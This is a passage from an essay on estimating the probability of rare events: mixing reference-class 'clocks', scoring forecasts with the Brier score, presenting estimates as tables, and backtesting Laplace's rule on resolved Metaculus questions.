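A range across clocks also ignores what the data show about which clock is better. Cattaneo's *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* points out the same problem with the usual way of updating a set of priors. Using the original anchored priors, clocks A and B give a range of 6 to 24 per cent. Adding a clock C with 9,900 past trials and 9,900 future ones raises the top of the range to 50 per cent, although a record with no events had a probability of only 1 per cent under clock C. The estimate from a mixture with equal initial weights rises only from 11.3 to 11.7 per cent when clock C is added.

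### One number or a table

A forecaster whose forecasts are scored usually has to give one number. The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

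The expected score is lowest when q equals p, so a forecaster who accepts the mixture's weights should report the mixture. In the example with clocks A and B, reporting the mixture of 11.3 per cent gives an expected score of 0.100, compared with 0.103 for clock A's forecast and 0.116 for clock B's.

These differences are small, and for rarer events they are almost zero. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, forecasting 1 per cent adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, even though the forecast is ten times too high. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores overemphasize questions with a high base rate. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has chosen the right trial unit and start date for a rare catastrophe.

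A decision-maker needs to know whether the choice of clock changes what they should do. Suppose a measure would prevent a loss of £10 million. If it costs £300,000, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 3 per cent, and the chance is above that under both clocks. If it costs £1 million, the threshold is 10 per cent. The measure is then worth buying under clock B and the mixture but not under clock A, so the decision depends on how much the buyer trusts the weights.

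The estimated effect of a policy can also depend on the clock. If clock B counts flights or laboratory work, a regulator could halve the number of future trials on that clock from 120 to 60.

| Clock | Weight | Current forecast | Forecast with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| B | 31% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Mixture | | 11.3% | 8.1% |

The limit has no effect on the risk if clock A is right, but nearly halves it if clock B is right. A regulator could not tell this from the 11.3 per cent figure alone.

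A table of estimates also makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* warns that the flexibility of base rates is dangerous when forecasters make too many arbitrary choices. But a table helps only if it includes every combination of trial unit and start date that the forecaster considered reasonable before seeing the results. For most decisions, the best report is probably a table that shows the weights, with the combined estimate below it, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

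### Tests on past questions

No one seems to have published a backtest of these mixtures, or of the formula for events that have never happened, on a fair sample of questions that have since been resolved. A backtest applies a method to past questions using only the information available at the time. Davidson lists one as future work, in which he would collect the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and check whether his method would have given them well-calibrated probabilities.

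In the closest existing test, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Grilo (2023) applied Laplace's rule to yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, treating each resolved question in a category as a trial. Across all questions, the rule had a Brier score of 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent, while the Metaculus community scored 0.127. On AI questions, the rule scored 0.248 and the community 0.210.

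The score also varied by category. Grilo gives 0.271 for the 35 questions under "Artificial intelligence" and 0.144 for the seven in a series on AI ambiguity. With so few questions, much of that difference could be luck. His trials were whole questions about different events, so the test shows that a category's past answers predict its next answer poorly, but it does not test forecasts based on how long an event has gone without happening.

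Some forecasters use time-based rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform, describes a version of Laplace's rule that counts daily trials from a chosen start date and compounds the resulting daily probability over the days remaining. After ten years without the event, this version gives a 63 per cent chance of it in the next ten. If the estimate is instead lowered after each further day without the event, the chance is 50 per cent. For a 90-day question, both methods give 2.4 per cent, so scores on short questions would be little help in judging which method is better over decades.

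The choice of questions could also bias a backtest. It would favour high forecasts if the questions covered only inventions that eventually arrived, and low ones if they covered only disasters that never came. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that platforms favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and that a backtest can include only questions that resolve within its time limit. Davidson's idea of using a list from 1920 avoids the worst of this bias if the list also includes predictions that people have since forgotten.

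Such a test could distinguish clocks that disagree as much as A and B. Over 50 comparable questions, clock A's forecasts imply about three events and clock B's about 12. But if one clock gave each event a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 2 per cent, the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 1, and a test of 50 questions could barely distinguish them.
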